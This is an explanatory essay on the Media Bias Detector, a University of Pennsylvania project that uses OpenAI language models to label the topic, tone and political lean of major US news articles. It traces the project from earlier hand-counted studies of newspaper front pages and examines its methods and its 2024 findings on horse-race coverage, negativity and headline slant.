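# The Media Bias Detector: David Rothschild, Duncan Watts and the use of language models to audit news coverage

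## Counting the news by hand, 2016 to 2023

The Media Bias Detector is a public website and dataset that tracks what major news publishers feature and how they write about it. It uses large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to label the topic, tone and political lean of each prominent article within about a day. The Computational Social Science Lab, which Duncan Watts directs at the University of Pennsylvania, launched the site in June 2024.

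David Rothschild is an economist at Microsoft Research in New York who also works on polling and prediction markets. He has a doctorate from Penn's Wharton School. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) lists him as one of several authors and credits him with helping to conceive the project, design its methods, and supervise and run it. Samar Haider and Jenny Wang wrote the software and checked its output with Amir Tohidi and Timothy Dörr.

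The project deals with two kinds of bias. Selection bias is a pattern in a publisher's choice of which topics, events or facts to cover and which to leave out. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an outlet that runs many stories on a frontrunner's rallies and few on the other candidates. Framing bias is a pattern in how a publisher presents what it covers, as when one article calls a protest a "riot" and another calls it a "peaceful demonstration".

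Fact-checking catches neither, because a fact-checker checks whether published claims are false. The rallies did happen, so every story about them passes, and nobody can check the stories that the outlet never ran. If a few people at the protest broke windows while the rest marched, both descriptions have some truth to them. Haider and colleagues point to an even harder case, "false equivalence", where a journalist gives two very unequal positions the same space and the coverage looks neutral.

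### Why they looked at mainstream news

After the 2016 US presidential election, much of the worry about misinformation settled on fabricated stories spreading through social media. Watts and Rothschild thought this was out of proportion, and in December 2017 they said so in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Don't blame the election on fake news. Blame it on the media*. They agreed that fake news was a real problem. But they did some arithmetic on the figures that people were repeating. BuzzFeed had reported that the 20 most popular fake stories on Facebook drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments between 1 August and Election Day. Facebook had more than 1.5 billion monthly users. If each of them did just one thing a day on the site, those 20 stories made up about 0.006 per cent of everything users did. (The sum leaves out every fake story below the top 20, so it is only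 a rough guide to the whole.)

Better evidence came in April 2020, when a team that included Rothschild and Watts published *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020). The team combined data from national panels of television viewers, desktop users and mobile users from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds. News took up at most 14.2 per cent of that time, and fake news took up 0.15 per cent, or about 1 per cent of news consumption. The share was this low even though the team's list of 98 fake-news sites included hyperpartisan ones such as Breitbart as well as outright frauds.

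This establishes how much fabricated news people consumed, but as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, a minute of it might influence people more than a minute of ordinary news. They also classified news by site or programme, so a misleading report on a respectable network counted as ordinary news. Their data therefore don't measure how much of mainstream news is skewed. Measuring that required people to read the articles.

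### The New York Times in 2016

For their 2017 article, Watts and Rothschild collected all 399 articles that appeared on the printed front page of The New York Times in the last 69 days of the 2016 campaign. Americans get roughly five times as much of their news from television as from the internet, but Watts and Rothschild gave two reasons for choosing the Times. It reaches policy elites as well as ordinary readers, and given its reputation, if it did not inform people about the issues, the information was probably not widely available anywhere.

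Two researchers read each article and found 150 that discussed the campaign. They put 80 of these in a miscellaneous group, which consisted of what journalists call horse-race coverage, or news about who is winning and by what strategy rather than what the candidates would do in office. A typical story described how a Republican split over Donald Trump had made more states competitive. Another 54 articles dealt with scandals and personal matters. The remaining 16 covered policy, but six of them mentioned an issue without describing what either candidate proposed, and only five compared the two candidates' plans.

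On 28 October the FBI director, James Comey, announced that he was reopening the investigation into Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server as secretary of state. From 29 October to 3 November, the Times ran ten front-page stories on the matter and none on policy. Watts and Rothschild concluded that the paper had given the emails as many front-page stories in six days as it gave all policy issues in 69. This is true if one counts only the ten policy stories with some detail about a candidate's position. By their wider count there were 16 policy stories, so the totals no longer match, though I doubt many readers would find that difference reassuring.

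The same front pages also contain an example of framing. The Times ran four front-page stories on the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and all four focused on problems in the insurance market. None mentioned one of the law's most popular parts, its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They also didn't explain that subsidies shielded most policyholders from the rising premiums. Someone who read all four stories could misjudge how the law was doing even if every statement in them was true.

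Rich Barlow, a commentator writing for the Boston radio station WBUR (2017), was not persuaded. Barlow had learned all about the accusations against Trump, from sexual assault to the fraud settlement over Trump University, by reading mainstream media. The front-page count gives this objection some support, since 29 of the 54 scandal stories were about Trump and 25 about Clinton. But in a larger count cited by Watts and Rothschild, researchers at Harvard and MIT found about 65,000 sentences on the Clinton-related email stories across mainstream outlets, compared with 40,000 on all of Trump's scandals together. So a diligent reader could find out about both candidates, but the emphasis was uneven. Barlow's reply also doesn't address the shortage of policy coverage.

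### Two front pages in 2022

Watts and Rothschild hoped that the Times would review its editorial habits. After the 2022 midterm elections, they examined its coverage again, this time with Elliot Pickens, Gideon Heltzer and Jenny Wang, and added The Washington Post to see whether the Times was unusual. They published their results in November 2023 in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Warped Front Pages*.

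Between 1 September and 8 November 2022 the Times printed 408 front-page articles, 219 of them on domestic politics. Only ten of those explained public policy in any detail. The Post's front page was similar, with 393 articles, of which 215 were on domestic politics and four discussed policy.

The coding rules favoured the policy label. Rothschild, Pickens and colleagues explain on the methods page for *Warped Front Pages* that they first asked whether an article gave any detail of a public policy. If it did, they labelled it policy whatever else it contained. If not, they considered "horse race" and then "palace intrigue", their name for the drama of people and parties around politics. But one rule had the opposite effect. The coders, like those in 2016, read only the text on the front page and ignored the continuation inside, so the figures are best read as a measure of front-page text.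 News stories tend to open with the event and leave the explanation for later, so some articles that explained a policy on an inside page may have counted as horse race.

The two papers differed more in their choice of subjects. Exit polls had shown that Democrats cared most about abortion and gun policy, and Republicans about crime, inflation and immigration. The Times ran 37 front-page articles on the Republican topics and seven on the Democratic ones, while the Post ran 20 and 15. That gap is large, but it depends on sorting topics by party, with three counted as Republican and two as Democratic. The article also accuses the Times of implying that Republicans had solutions to crime and inflation when they did not. This is a political opinion that counting front-page articles could not confirm.

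The Times's leaders had defended their approach before the study came out. Dean Baquet, the outgoing editor, said in early 2022 that he had no regrets about the Clinton email stories. A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher, wrote in 2023 that objectivity, or "open-minded inquiry", was still worth striving for. Rothschild and his co-authors answered that news judgement is subjective whatever editors call it. Their best evidence is that the Times and the Post, choosing from the same events each day, overlapped in only about a third of their front-page stories.

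Rothschild has repeated this point. "God did not decree what the news is," he told the podcast It's All Journalism in July 2024; editors choose it. He added that there is no right answer to how many stories a subject deserves. This is in slight tension with his complaint that newspapers publish too much horse race and too little policy. On the Media Bias Detector blog, he reported that the new tool had found the same imbalance in 2024, and he borrowed the press critic Jay Rosen's slogan that journalists should cover the stakes, not the odds. The two positions are compatible, but the second is a view about what journalism is for, which can't be derived from the counts alone.

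### From the page to the public

A front-page count shows what a newspaper printed, but not who read it or what they made of it. In *Measuring the news and its impact on democracy*, Watts, Rothschild and Mobius (2021) proposed a research programme that would also cover those steps. They distinguish four layers: production (what publishers and broadcasters put out), consumption (what reaches people, and by which route), absorption (what people come away knowing or believing), and action (voting, protest and other political activity).

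Each layer requires different data. Researchers can collect articles and broadcasts to study production, but to study consumption they need panels of people who let a company record what they watch and read. To study absorption, they need polls and experiments. The distinction matters because many stories have almost no readers, and people who do read a story may not understand or believe it.

The 2017 article's boldest suggestion was that the Comey affair and its effect on undecided voters could have tipped the election. Watts and Rothschild had measured front-page coverage of the email story, but testing the suggestion would also require finding out which readers saw that coverage, how it affected their opinion of Clinton, and whether that changed their votes.

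The 2021 paper also argues for watching mainstream outlets because, slanted or not, they can spread falsehoods by repeating them. In 2009 Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote that the Affordable Care Act would create "death panels", and more than 700 mainstream articles repeated the claim even after fact-checkers had debunked it.

Much of what Watts and colleagues proposed resembles the later tool. They called for a shared, open collection of news data and for public dashboards that would show coverage up to the previous day, whereas published studies show coverage from months or years earlier. They also planned to study whether selection or framing contributes more to a publication's partisanship. Watts and Rothschild had already worked with Markus Mobius, the third author, on a forerunner called Project Ratio, which grouped related articles and displayed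 them on a web dashboard without using large language models.

### What the older methods could not do

Labelling articles by hand took too much work to keep up across many publishers in anything close to real time. For the 2022 study, two authors independently gave each of 801 front-page articles a category, a topic and a coverage type. A third author coded the articles on which they disagreed, and the group then discussed them, sometimes without reaching full agreement. The results came out more than a year after the election. A single publisher can put out hundreds of articles a day, according to the lab's Penn Media Accountability Project (PennMAP).

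Counting keywords is much faster than classifying articles by hand, but much cruder. Watts and colleagues give the example of a search for "Hillary Clinton emails", which returns articles that contain those words but are about something else, and misses articles on the subject that use different words. The 2017 study had the same problem. To check whether the front page was representative, Watts and Rothschild also applied word lists to the headlines and opening paragraphs of the Times's online coverage. They found 291 articles on scandals or personal matters and 70 on policy, a ratio close to that of the front page. But their list of Trump scandal words included "tax", which would match stories about his tax plan as well as stories about his unreleased tax returns. They went through the policy matches by hand, which reduced the time saved by automating the count.

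Commercial rating companies instead gave each publisher an overall position. AllSides sorts outlets into five categories from "Left" to "Right". Henry Brechter, its editor in chief, told the Columbia Journalism Review for *Bias Busters* (2025) that the company's system felt "too confined to the left/right binary". In February 2026, AllSides (2026) introduced a review method in which six reviewers of mixed politics rate 15 headlines and seven full articles, and the company combines their scores into one rating. The Bulwark, the first outlet reviewed this way, moved from "Lean Right" to "Left".

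Ad Fontes Media's Media Bias Chart places news sources on two axes, political bias and reliability. Otero, Von Wald and colleagues (2024), in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, describe how panels of three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, score individual articles. The company then averages the scores for each source, giving extra weight to extreme or unreliable articles. It says The New York Times skews left on the chart and The Wall Street Journal skews right largely because of their opinion sections. Someone who reads only the news pages learns little from such an average, which also hides any difference between a paper's coverage of topics such as immigration and the economy.

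Ad Fontes scores individual articles as well as publishers, and readers can look up the article scores on its interactive chart. Since August 2023 the company has also had a machine-learning model that imitates its analysts. By the end of 2024 the model was rating more than 120,000 articles a day for commercial clients. But its scores still use the same two axes and don't record which topics a publisher favours or neglects.

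Watts dates the change to the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI-Powered Bias Detector Transforms News Analysis* that no earlier method could do this kind of classification well enough at scale. A keyword list only matches strings of letters, whereas a large language model can process the whole article and choose its topic from a list. Researchers can also give the model a new question without first training it on thousands of labelled examples. "Two years ago I would have said this can't be done," Watts told The Pennsylvania Gazette, Penn's alumni magazine, in the summer of 2024. His lab had begun building the tool in January 2024.

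## Building the tool in 2024 and how it labels an article

Watts and his colleagues wanted to launch the site before Joe Biden and Donald Trump debated on 27 June 2024. They launched it on 25 June, Scheffler (2024) reported for Penn Engineering. "We built the whole thing from scratch in six months," Watts told The Pennsylvania Gazette. The data journalism company Polygraph made the charts. The project's funders are Richard Jay Mack, the Knight Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency.

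In the summer of 2024, Fox News ran a story in which the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh Jennings talked about the patriotism she felt at the Paris Olympics. Haider and colleagues included it among ten sample articles they published with all their article-level labels. It's a useful example, partly because one of its labels is doubtful.

### Collecting the articles

The tool takes a snapshot of each publisher's homepage five times a day, at 6 a.m., 10 a.m., 2 p.m., 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. Eastern Time. It ranks the articles by their distance from the top of the page, the size of their headlines, and the presence and size of any images. It stores the text of the top 30, but it has the language model label only the top 20 to keep costs down. The tool excludes videos, podcasts and photo galleries.

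Larger news collections such as GDELT and Media Cloud generally treat a story at the top of the homepage the same as one deep in a section page. The ranking lets the lab study which stories publishers chose to display prominently. But, as Haider and colleagues acknowledge, the tool misses any story that never reaches the top 20 or that appears and disappears between two snapshots. Paywalls and broken links leave further gaps.

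Many stories stay on a homepage for hours, so the software compares web addresses and keeps one copy of each story. In 2024 it collected just over 140,000 different articles from the ten original publishers, or about 38 per publisher per day. A publisher that changes its top stories quickly contributes more articles than one that leaves them up. The share of a publisher's articles on a subject is therefore a safer basis for comparison than the raw number, and the site can display either.

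The software then removes advertisements, stock phrases such as requests for an email address, and mentions of the publisher that aren't part of the story. The team tailors this work to each news site because their layouts vary so much. They began with only ten sites partly for this reason, and partly because a few large outlets influence the news agenda much more than thousands of small ones do.

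### Choosing a topic

GPT-4o-mini, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, picks a topic for the article from a fixed list, then a subtopic from those under that topic. The list has 33 topics and 162 subtopics, which fall into six categories: politics, culture and lifestyle, business and economy, disaster and incidents, sports, and science and technology. The volleyball story went under "Sports - Other", with the subtopic "Olympics".

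The team started the list with the topics they had assigned by hand to the 2022 front pages. Next they let the model label a month of news in its own words and checked which of its topics were missing from the list. Then they asked the model to choose from the revised list or suggest an addition, and repeated this several times. They still add topics when articles don't fit the existing ones.

Each article gets exactly one topic and one subtopic. This makes the labels more accurate and the totals easier to add up, but some articles fit more than one label. A story about American involvement in a foreign conflict could go under "foreign policy" or "war and international conflict". The team also files a topic under politics when it could belong to several categories. In the list Wang and colleagues published, the politics category included education and the environment, so it is broader than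 its name suggests.

The single label also makes it hard to compare the tool's horse-race figures with those from 2022. The 2022 coding rules favoured the policy label, whereas the model is told only to choose the topic that fits. If an article spent two paragraphs on the candidates' tax plans and twenty on swing states, the 2022 coders would have called it policy, while the model would probably call it horse race.

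### Lean, tone and type

The larger model, GPT-4o, assigns the labels that take more judgement. One of these is lean, the extent to which an article aligns, explicitly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of one party over the other. Scores range from -5 (strong support for Democrats) to +5 (strong support for Republicans), with 0 meaning no clear lean.

An article can be scored as leaning Democratic or Republican without mentioning either party. The Media Bias Detector's *Methodology* page says the model tends to score stories about reproductive rights as Democratic because it associates the issue with Democratic voters. One of the ten samples, a Guardian column, condemned racist riots in Britain, where neither party stands for election. The model still gave it -5, on the grounds that opposing racism and the far right matches Democratic positions. A publisher's average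 lean therefore depends on which subjects it covers as well as how it writes about them.

Tone is how negative (-5) or positive (+5) an article is overall. It too depends on the events as well as the writing, so a low score doesn't show that a journalist made the news sound worse than it was. An Associated Press analysis of Israeli strikes in Beirut and Tehran scored -4 for tone and 0 for lean. It covered assassinations and the risk of a wider war, which are hard to write about positively.

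The model also sorts articles into three types. A news report gives a factual account of an event, a news analysis adds context and interpretation, and an opinion piece argues for the writer's view. Visitors to the site can filter by type, so someone who wants to examine a newspaper's reporting can leave out its opinion pieces.

For lean and tone, the model has to write a short analysis before it gives a numerical score. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so writing the analysis first lets it inform the score instead of only justifying one already given. Haider and colleagues say this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, makes the scores more consistent. It also gives people an explanation to check, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the score is right.

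The model classed the volleyball story as a news report and gave it +5 for tone and +3 for lean. Its explanation for the lean was that patriotism and national pride are often associated with Republicans, but it also mentioned that the article featured Fox News Digital, which it described as "a media outlet known for its conservative leanings". The model does not assign a lean to every sports story. An Associated Press story about a Turkish shooter at the same Olympics scored 0.

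The team doesn't tell the model who published an article, because it might then score the publisher's reputation instead of the text. The average lean of Fox News would then partly reflect what people already thought of Fox News. But the cleaning step leaves in mentions of the publisher that are part of the story, and one evidently remained here. Ten samples are too few to tell how often this happens. The risk is probably greatest for outlets that often refer to their own interviews and reporting.

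The model scores each headline separately, using the same questions plus the article's topic for context. The volleyball headline got +1 for lean, two points closer to neutral than the article. The site groups the eleven possible scores into five bands, so the headline falls in "Neutral" and the article in "Neutral Leaning Republican".

### Sentences and quotations

GPT-4o also labels every sentence. It receives the whole article as a numbered list, because a sentence such as "She rejected the plan" means little without the sentences around it. Each one gets three labels:

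- **Type** is fact, opinion, borderline, quote or other. "Fact" means only that evidence could prove or disprove the sentence, so a false claim can be a "fact".
- **Tone** is positive, negative or neutral.
- **Focus** is the party that the sentence refers to: Democrat, Republican, both or neither.

The team doesn't score single sentences for lean because those ratings didn't seem reliable. Focus is easier to label because the model only has to identify whom a sentence is about, not which side it favors.

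To get a focus score for a whole article, Haider and colleagues count each sentence about Republicans as +1, each sentence about Democrats as -1 and all others as 0, and take the average. For example, a 40-sentence article with 12 sentences about Republicans, 4 about Democrats and 24 about both or neither has a focus score of (12 - 4) / 40 = 0.2. The scale runs from -1, if every sentence is about Democrats, to +1, if every sentence is about Republicans.

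The score would be 0.2 whether the 12 Republican sentences were praise, criticism or a list of committee members. An article with 8 Republican sentences and no Democratic ones would also score 0.2. A score of 0 could come from an article that mentions neither party or from one that gives them equal attention. The focus score is therefore most useful alongside lean, which indicates whom the article favours.

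GPT-4o processes quotations in a separate pass, because the speaker's name and job may appear several paragraphs away from the quoted words. For each direct quotation, it records the speaker's name, occupation and affiliation where the article gives them. It also assigns a field, such as politics or law enforcement, and a role, such as expert, spokesperson or eyewitness. A publisher can slant a story without stating an opinion by mostly quoting one side, and researchers can use these records to count how often that happens. The records leave out people whose views the journalist only paraphrased.

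### Grouping articles into events

Topics are too broad for comparing how two publishers covered the same news, so each day the tool also groups articles into events, which are sets of at least three articles about the same happening.

An OpenAI embedding model first turns each article into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content. Articles about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The software measures how similar two articles are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It compares every pair of articles from the same day and links those that score 0.85 or more. The team chose this threshold by looking at the groups that different values produced.

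The software then puts together all articles that are connected by links, even indirectly. Suppose that article A describes a hurricane hitting the coast, B covers the hurricane and the governor's evacuation order, and C is about the governor's handling of the evacuation. The similarities might be:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.86 | Yes |
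| A and C | 0.79 | No |

A and C are not similar enough to link directly, but both link to B, so all three end up in one group.

This method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how many events a day contains, but a long chain of links can join articles that have little to do with each other, so a language model checks the result. GPT-4o-mini gives each group a title based on its headlines, and GPT-4o looks through the headlines of the remaining articles and adds any that belong. GPT-4o also flags articles in each group that don't fit. On 1 October 2024, the day of the vice-presidential debate, 361 of 791 articles were grouped into 22 events. The largest, on the conflict between Israel and Iran, had 75 articles, while a Verizon outage had three.

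An exclusive that no other publisher picks up won't become an event unless the outlet that broke it runs several articles on it. The tool also treats an ongoing story as a new event each day. It originally grouped articles over three days, but the team cut this to one to keep up with the news, according to Wang and colleagues.

Within each event, the software groups the sentences labelled as facts in the same way, using a smaller embedding model and a lower threshold of 0.8. GPT-4o-mini then condenses each group into one sentence. Visitors to the events page can see the most repeated facts and which publishers included or omitted them, and compare the original wordings.

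### Why the tool gives no bias score

Watts at first expected the tool to score or rank outlets by bias. He gave up the idea because, as he told The Pennsylvania Gazette, "you can't really measure bias directly". To call an article biased by three points, the team would need to know what an unbiased article on the subject would look like, and people disagree about that for the same reasons that they disagree about politics. On PennMAP's *About* page, the team acknowledges that its members have opinions about which stories matter most and that these opinions are biased too.

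Instead they measure properties that people with different politics might agree on. A Democrat and a Republican could both accept that an article is about the economy, has a positive tone and favours Democrats, and still disagree about whether it's accurate or worth publishing. The tool then compares publishers with each other, or tracks one publisher over time. It can show that one newspaper ran twice as many immigration stories as another, but not which number was right.

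The labels also spare the team from having to separate selection bias from framing bias, which is difficult. Haider and colleagues describe a journalist who writes a gloomy article about the economy that emphasises inflation and leaves out high employment and rising wages. This could be called framing, because the journalist chose the economy as a subject and presented it negatively, or selection, because the journalist chose some facts over others.

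As a result, the tool can't detect false equivalence, also called false balance, within an article. An article that treats unequal claims as equal could score 0 for lean, the same as a fair report on a real dispute. Comparing publishers wouldn't reveal the problem if they all did it. Haider and colleagues suggest that outside data, such as official economic figures, could support firmer claims in some cases, but many political disputes have no such figures to settle them.

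In a 2024 essay that the team cites, D. Williams draws the more pessimistic conclusion that there can't be a science of misleading content. The team is sympathetic to this view but thinks that counting simpler things is still useful. That seems right, provided that readers treat the counts as evidence for an argument about bias and not as a verdict. The name "Media Bias Detector" doesn't help readers do this, and the team considered calling it something like the "Media Observer". The order of publishers on the events page doesn't help either. At launch it ran from HuffPost to Breitbart, based on how many strongly Democratic and strongly Republican articles each had published. A visitor could easily mistake this ranking by lean for a ranking by bias.

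### Growth since the launch

In May 2025 the lab added eleven publishers to the original ten. Three are regional newspapers (the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and Minnesota's Star Tribune), and three specialise in business news (Bloomberg, CNBC and the Financial Times). The others are Reuters, the BBC, Newsmax, The Daily Wire and the New York Post. The tool still covers only written news, though the team plans to add television, podcasts and social media. Watts has already studied television news in a separate project with Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026).

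The 2024 launch also included a weekly national poll on where Americans got their news and which topics they were aware of. The site calls this "absorption", as Watts, Rothschild and Mobius had in 2021. A topic counted if respondents remembered it from the previous week or brought it up in their own words. The 2026 paper on the tool doesn't mention the poll, and it's unclear whether the poll still runs.

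That paper appeared in the journal Science Advances on 9 September 2026, with the code and the labels for the 2024 articles. *New Tools to Audit LLMs and Study the Media*, an October 2026 newsletter from Penn MEDIATED, the university's centre for media, technology and democracy, invited others to build on the code and labels. The project's code repository lists what the dataset contains: a link to each article, its labels, the model's explanations, and the number of sentences of each type, tone and focus. Anyone can recalculate a focus score from these counts. The list doesn't include the articles' full text, so researchers who want to try a different model would have to collect the articles again, some of them from behind paywalls. The lab may also have to relabel the articles with a different model, because OpenAI could withdraw the models the lab uses, and labels from a replacement might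 not match the old ones.

The team also plans to extend the data backwards, using homepages saved by the Internet Archive in place of live snapshots. They intend to extend coverage of the eleven newer publishers back to January 2024, and then coverage of all 21 to earlier years. Watts has said he would like to reach 2015. If the archive saved the homepages often enough, the lab could then apply the same labels to news about the 2016 campaign, which he and Rothschild had studied through a single newspaper's front page.

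## What the tool found in 2024 news coverage

The day before the Media Bias Detector site opened, Rothschild described on its blog what had struck him in the data. The biggest political subjects were the 2024 election, the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza, and Donald Trump's legal troubles. Fox News and the Associated Press ran many crime stories, while Fox News and Breitbart gave immigration a disproportionate share of their coverage. All ten publishers ran comparatively little on democracy, the environment, guns and reproductive rights, which Rothschild considers core Democratic topics. Political news was very negative at every publisher, while news about sports and culture was overwhelmingly positive.

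Rothschild then looked at The New York Times alone, which had published 324 articles on the presidential horse race. When he included the races for governor, House and Senate, only the Gaza war had received more coverage. He thought this confirmed the front-page studies, and wrote that even the most admired newspapers would rather entertain readers with the candidates' chances of winning than inform them about what was at stake in the election.

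The count alone doesn't establish this. Rothschild gives no matching total for the newspaper's policy articles, and the number of horse-race stories doesn't show whether editors were trying to entertain anyone.

In the project's poll, Rothschild found that Democrats and Republicans both knew a lot about Trump's legal troubles, while independents knew less about almost everything. Republicans recalled more about immigration and crime, and Democrats more about reproductive rights and the environment. But those two Democratic topics ranked below the two Republican ones, and democracy and gun safety ranked too low to appear on his chart. Rothschild points out that this resembles the pattern in the coverage. People may remember immigration because Fox News covers it, but they may also choose Fox News because they already care about immigration.

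### The horse race against policy

Haider and colleagues later compared horse-race and policy coverage at all ten publishers for the whole of 2024. They found more than four times as many articles on the horse race as on all policy topics combined. Breitbart's immigration coverage made up a notable share of the policy articles, so the imbalance at the other nine was probably even larger. Breitbart's share also suggests that the amount of policy coverage is an imperfect sign of good journalism.

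The ratio has changed between versions of the study. Haider and colleagues counted over 8,000 horse-race articles and 3,000 policy articles in their September 2025 preprint, which is closer to three to one. The final collection is smaller, with just over 140,000 articles instead of more than 150,000. But if the horse-race total stayed at about 8,000, the team would have had to drop a third of the policy articles to reach the final ratio of four to one. It seems more likely that the team changed the labels or which subtopics counted as policy.

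The comparison depends heavily on which subtopics it includes. These have names such as "Immigration Policy and Reform", or names that include words like "legislation" and "regulation". An article about a policy can easily be filed under a different subtopic. One of the ten published samples is a Breitbart report on a New York court that let Texas continue busing migrants to the city. The model filed it under "Government Action", which doesn't appear to be one of the policy subtopics.

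The horse-race label is fairly broad and includes campaign news that isn't mainly about polls. The model applied it to a USA Today report that Kamala Harris had secured the Democratic nomination, and to a Breitbart piece in which a Trump spokeswoman called the Harris ticket the most left-wing ever.

On the preprint's figures, about 5,000 more policy articles, only around 3 per cent of the collection, would have closed the gap between policy articles and those about the election contest. Politics made up more than half of all articles, so most political articles belonged to neither group, and a broader definition of policy could include many of them. The published data include every article's subtopic, so other researchers can test a broader definition. Until they do, the safest reading is that news outlets published far more articles about the election contest than articles mainly about proposed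 or existing rules.

A separate study by Ayse Lokmanoglu of Boston University and her co-authors found a similar pattern. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds media coverage of the 2024 presidential race favored political spectacle* that they used software to find groups of words that tend to appear together in 37,321 articles from five large newspapers. The share of campaign articles rose sharply around events such as Joe Biden's withdrawal, while domestic policy coverage declined as the election approached. But the researchers kept only articles that named Biden, Trump or Harris in the headline or opening. This would have excluded a story about hospital funding that mentioned none of them, so their study may also understate policy coverage.

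Haider and colleagues think their ratio casts doubt on news organisations' claims to inform citizens about the most important issues in an election. Joseph Kahn, the Times's executive editor, has cited the paper's reporting on Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, as proof that it scrutinises policy. The Media Bias Detector describes his defence in *New York Times*, a post about the paper's coverage of Biden's age. A few long investigations could tell readers more than hundreds of short items, but counting articles gives every article the same weight.

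### Why The Wall Street Journal looks neutral

A publisher's lean can vary a lot by topic. Haider and colleagues found that The New York Times leaned Democratic on the environment but was close to neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned Republican on both. In June, Rothschild had noticed that Fox News and Breitbart were neutral or Republican on every political topic, even those he thought naturally favoured Democrats, while HuffPost and The Guardian were neutral or Democratic on many topics, but not all.

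The Wall Street Journal scored as the most neutral of the ten, although many people consider it conservative. Haider and colleagues attribute this largely to its heavy coverage of business and the economy, which tends to be less partisan than political news. Suppose two newspapers both average +2 on politics and 0 on business. If politics makes up 80 per cent of the first paper's articles and 30 per cent of the second's, and the rest are about business, their overall averages are +1.6 and +0.6. The second paper looks much more neutral, even though their political coverage is equally partisan on average.

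A publisher's average lean can also be near zero because opposite leans on different topics cancel out. In the preprint, Haider and colleagues reported that the Journal leaned Democratic on the environment and Republican on the Trump administration. They also cautioned that "most neutral" applies only to this set of ten publishers.

Television has a similar pattern. Dutta and colleagues found that the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to neutral from 2013 to 2025. The networks gave about three-quarters of their airtime to crime and a miscellaneous group that included weather and sport, and these were the least partisan subjects on every station. But the broadcast networks were also less partisan than the cable channels on every topic, so their choice of subjects explains only part of their neutrality.

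Comparing publishers within a topic also helps with the model's tendency to associate some subjects with a party. Wang and colleagues give the examples of climate change with Democrats and immigration with Republicans. Part of the Times's Democratic lean on the environment may therefore come from the subject. But if the model shifts every publisher's environmental articles in the same direction, the gap between the Times and Fox News should remain. The comparison is even more reliable when both cover the same event, because two publishers can write about very different things within the topic of the environment.

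### Bad news and gloomy reporting

Haider and colleagues averaged tone across the 20 most common topics and found that most news was negative. Every topic that scored below the overall average was political, except weather and natural disasters. Politics also received the most coverage, so a typical reader of these homepages would have seen a lot of negative news.

Part of this probably reflects the events of the year, which included wars, criminal trials and an assassination attempt on a presidential candidate. Haider and colleagues say their measure captures both selection and framing, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

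One sample article that illustrates the difficulty is USA Today's August 2024 profile of Paul Whelan, a former Marine whom Russia had just released in a prisoner swap. The release was good news, and the model gave the headline +4 for tone. But it gave the article -2, because much of the text described his detention and its harsh conditions. It's hard to call this background gloomy framing, since readers needed it to understand why his release mattered.

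A better test would compare several publishers' articles about the same event. If one publisher's articles about a court ruling were consistently more negative than the others', the ruling couldn't explain the difference. The more negative publisher might still be the more accurate one.

Lokmanoglu's team also found negative coverage, though the typical article in their study was only slightly below neutral. They scored articles by counting positive and negative words, which has the same problem, because a plain summary of Trump's criminal trial would contain many negative words. Articles that mentioned Trump were negative for most of the period before the election, and Harris received a temporary boost after the Democratic convention, according to Dolan. Articles that mentioned politicians from both parties were persistently negative, perhaps because journalists tend to mention both parties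 in the same article when they are fighting.

Rothschild worries that constant negativity could make people nihilistic about politics and democracy. Haider and colleagues raise a similar concern about cynicism, citing earlier research. They studied what publishers put on their homepages, so they can't show whether the negativity had that effect on readers.

### Headlines and the articles beneath them

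Many people see a headline without opening the article. Haider and colleagues cite a study in which more than 75 per cent of the news articles shared on Facebook were shared by users who hadn't clicked on them. So it would matter if headlines had a different slant from the text.

On average, headlines leaned slightly more Republican than their articles. The difference was largest in business and economics, where the articles were fairly neutral but the headlines leaned Republican. In politics, the articles leaned slightly Democratic and the headlines were close to neutral.

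In politics coverage, a "more Republican" headline is one that leans less Democratic than its article. This shift could happen without any editorial slant, because a headline has few words that could indicate a lean. If short texts tend to score closer to zero, and political articles lean slightly Democratic on average, their headlines will appear to shift towards Republicans. The Guardian column about racist riots in Britain scored -5 and its headline scored -2, a three-point shift towards Republicans, although the headline still leaned Democratic. In five of the ten published samples, the headline and article had different lean scores, and four of those five headlines were closer to zero.

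Haider and colleagues reply that length and style can't explain the result. If they did, headlines should also differ from articles in tone, but the average tone of the two is almost the same.

The averages by subject weaken this reply. In sports, culture and health, where articles are usually positive, headlines were less positive. In politics and disasters, where articles are usually negative, headlines were about as negative or slightly less so. This is roughly what one would expect if short texts score closer to neutral. These opposite shifts cancel out in the overall average for tone, but they may not for lean if more of the articles lean Democratic.

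This explanation doesn't work for business news, because its articles already scored near zero and its headlines scored further from it. Business news is therefore the best evidence for a real difference between headlines and articles, but the two weren't measured identically there either. Only the headline prompt included the article's topic, subtopic and category. The model already associates some topics with a party, so including them might have affected how it scored an ambiguous headline.

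The tone comparison can't rule this out, even though the headline prompt for tone included the same labels, because a topic could suggest a party without suggesting that the news is good or bad. The team could test the explanation by scoring the headlines without the labels, or the articles with them. It's unclear how much of the shift comes from editors' choices.

### Mentioning a party and attacking it

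The tool also measured focus, the balance of sentences about Republicans and Democrats. Publishers that leaned more Democratic focused more on Republicans than publishers that leaned Republican did. The average across all ten publishers also tilted towards Republicans, which isn't very surprising given that Trump ran for president, stood trial and survived a shooting in 2024.

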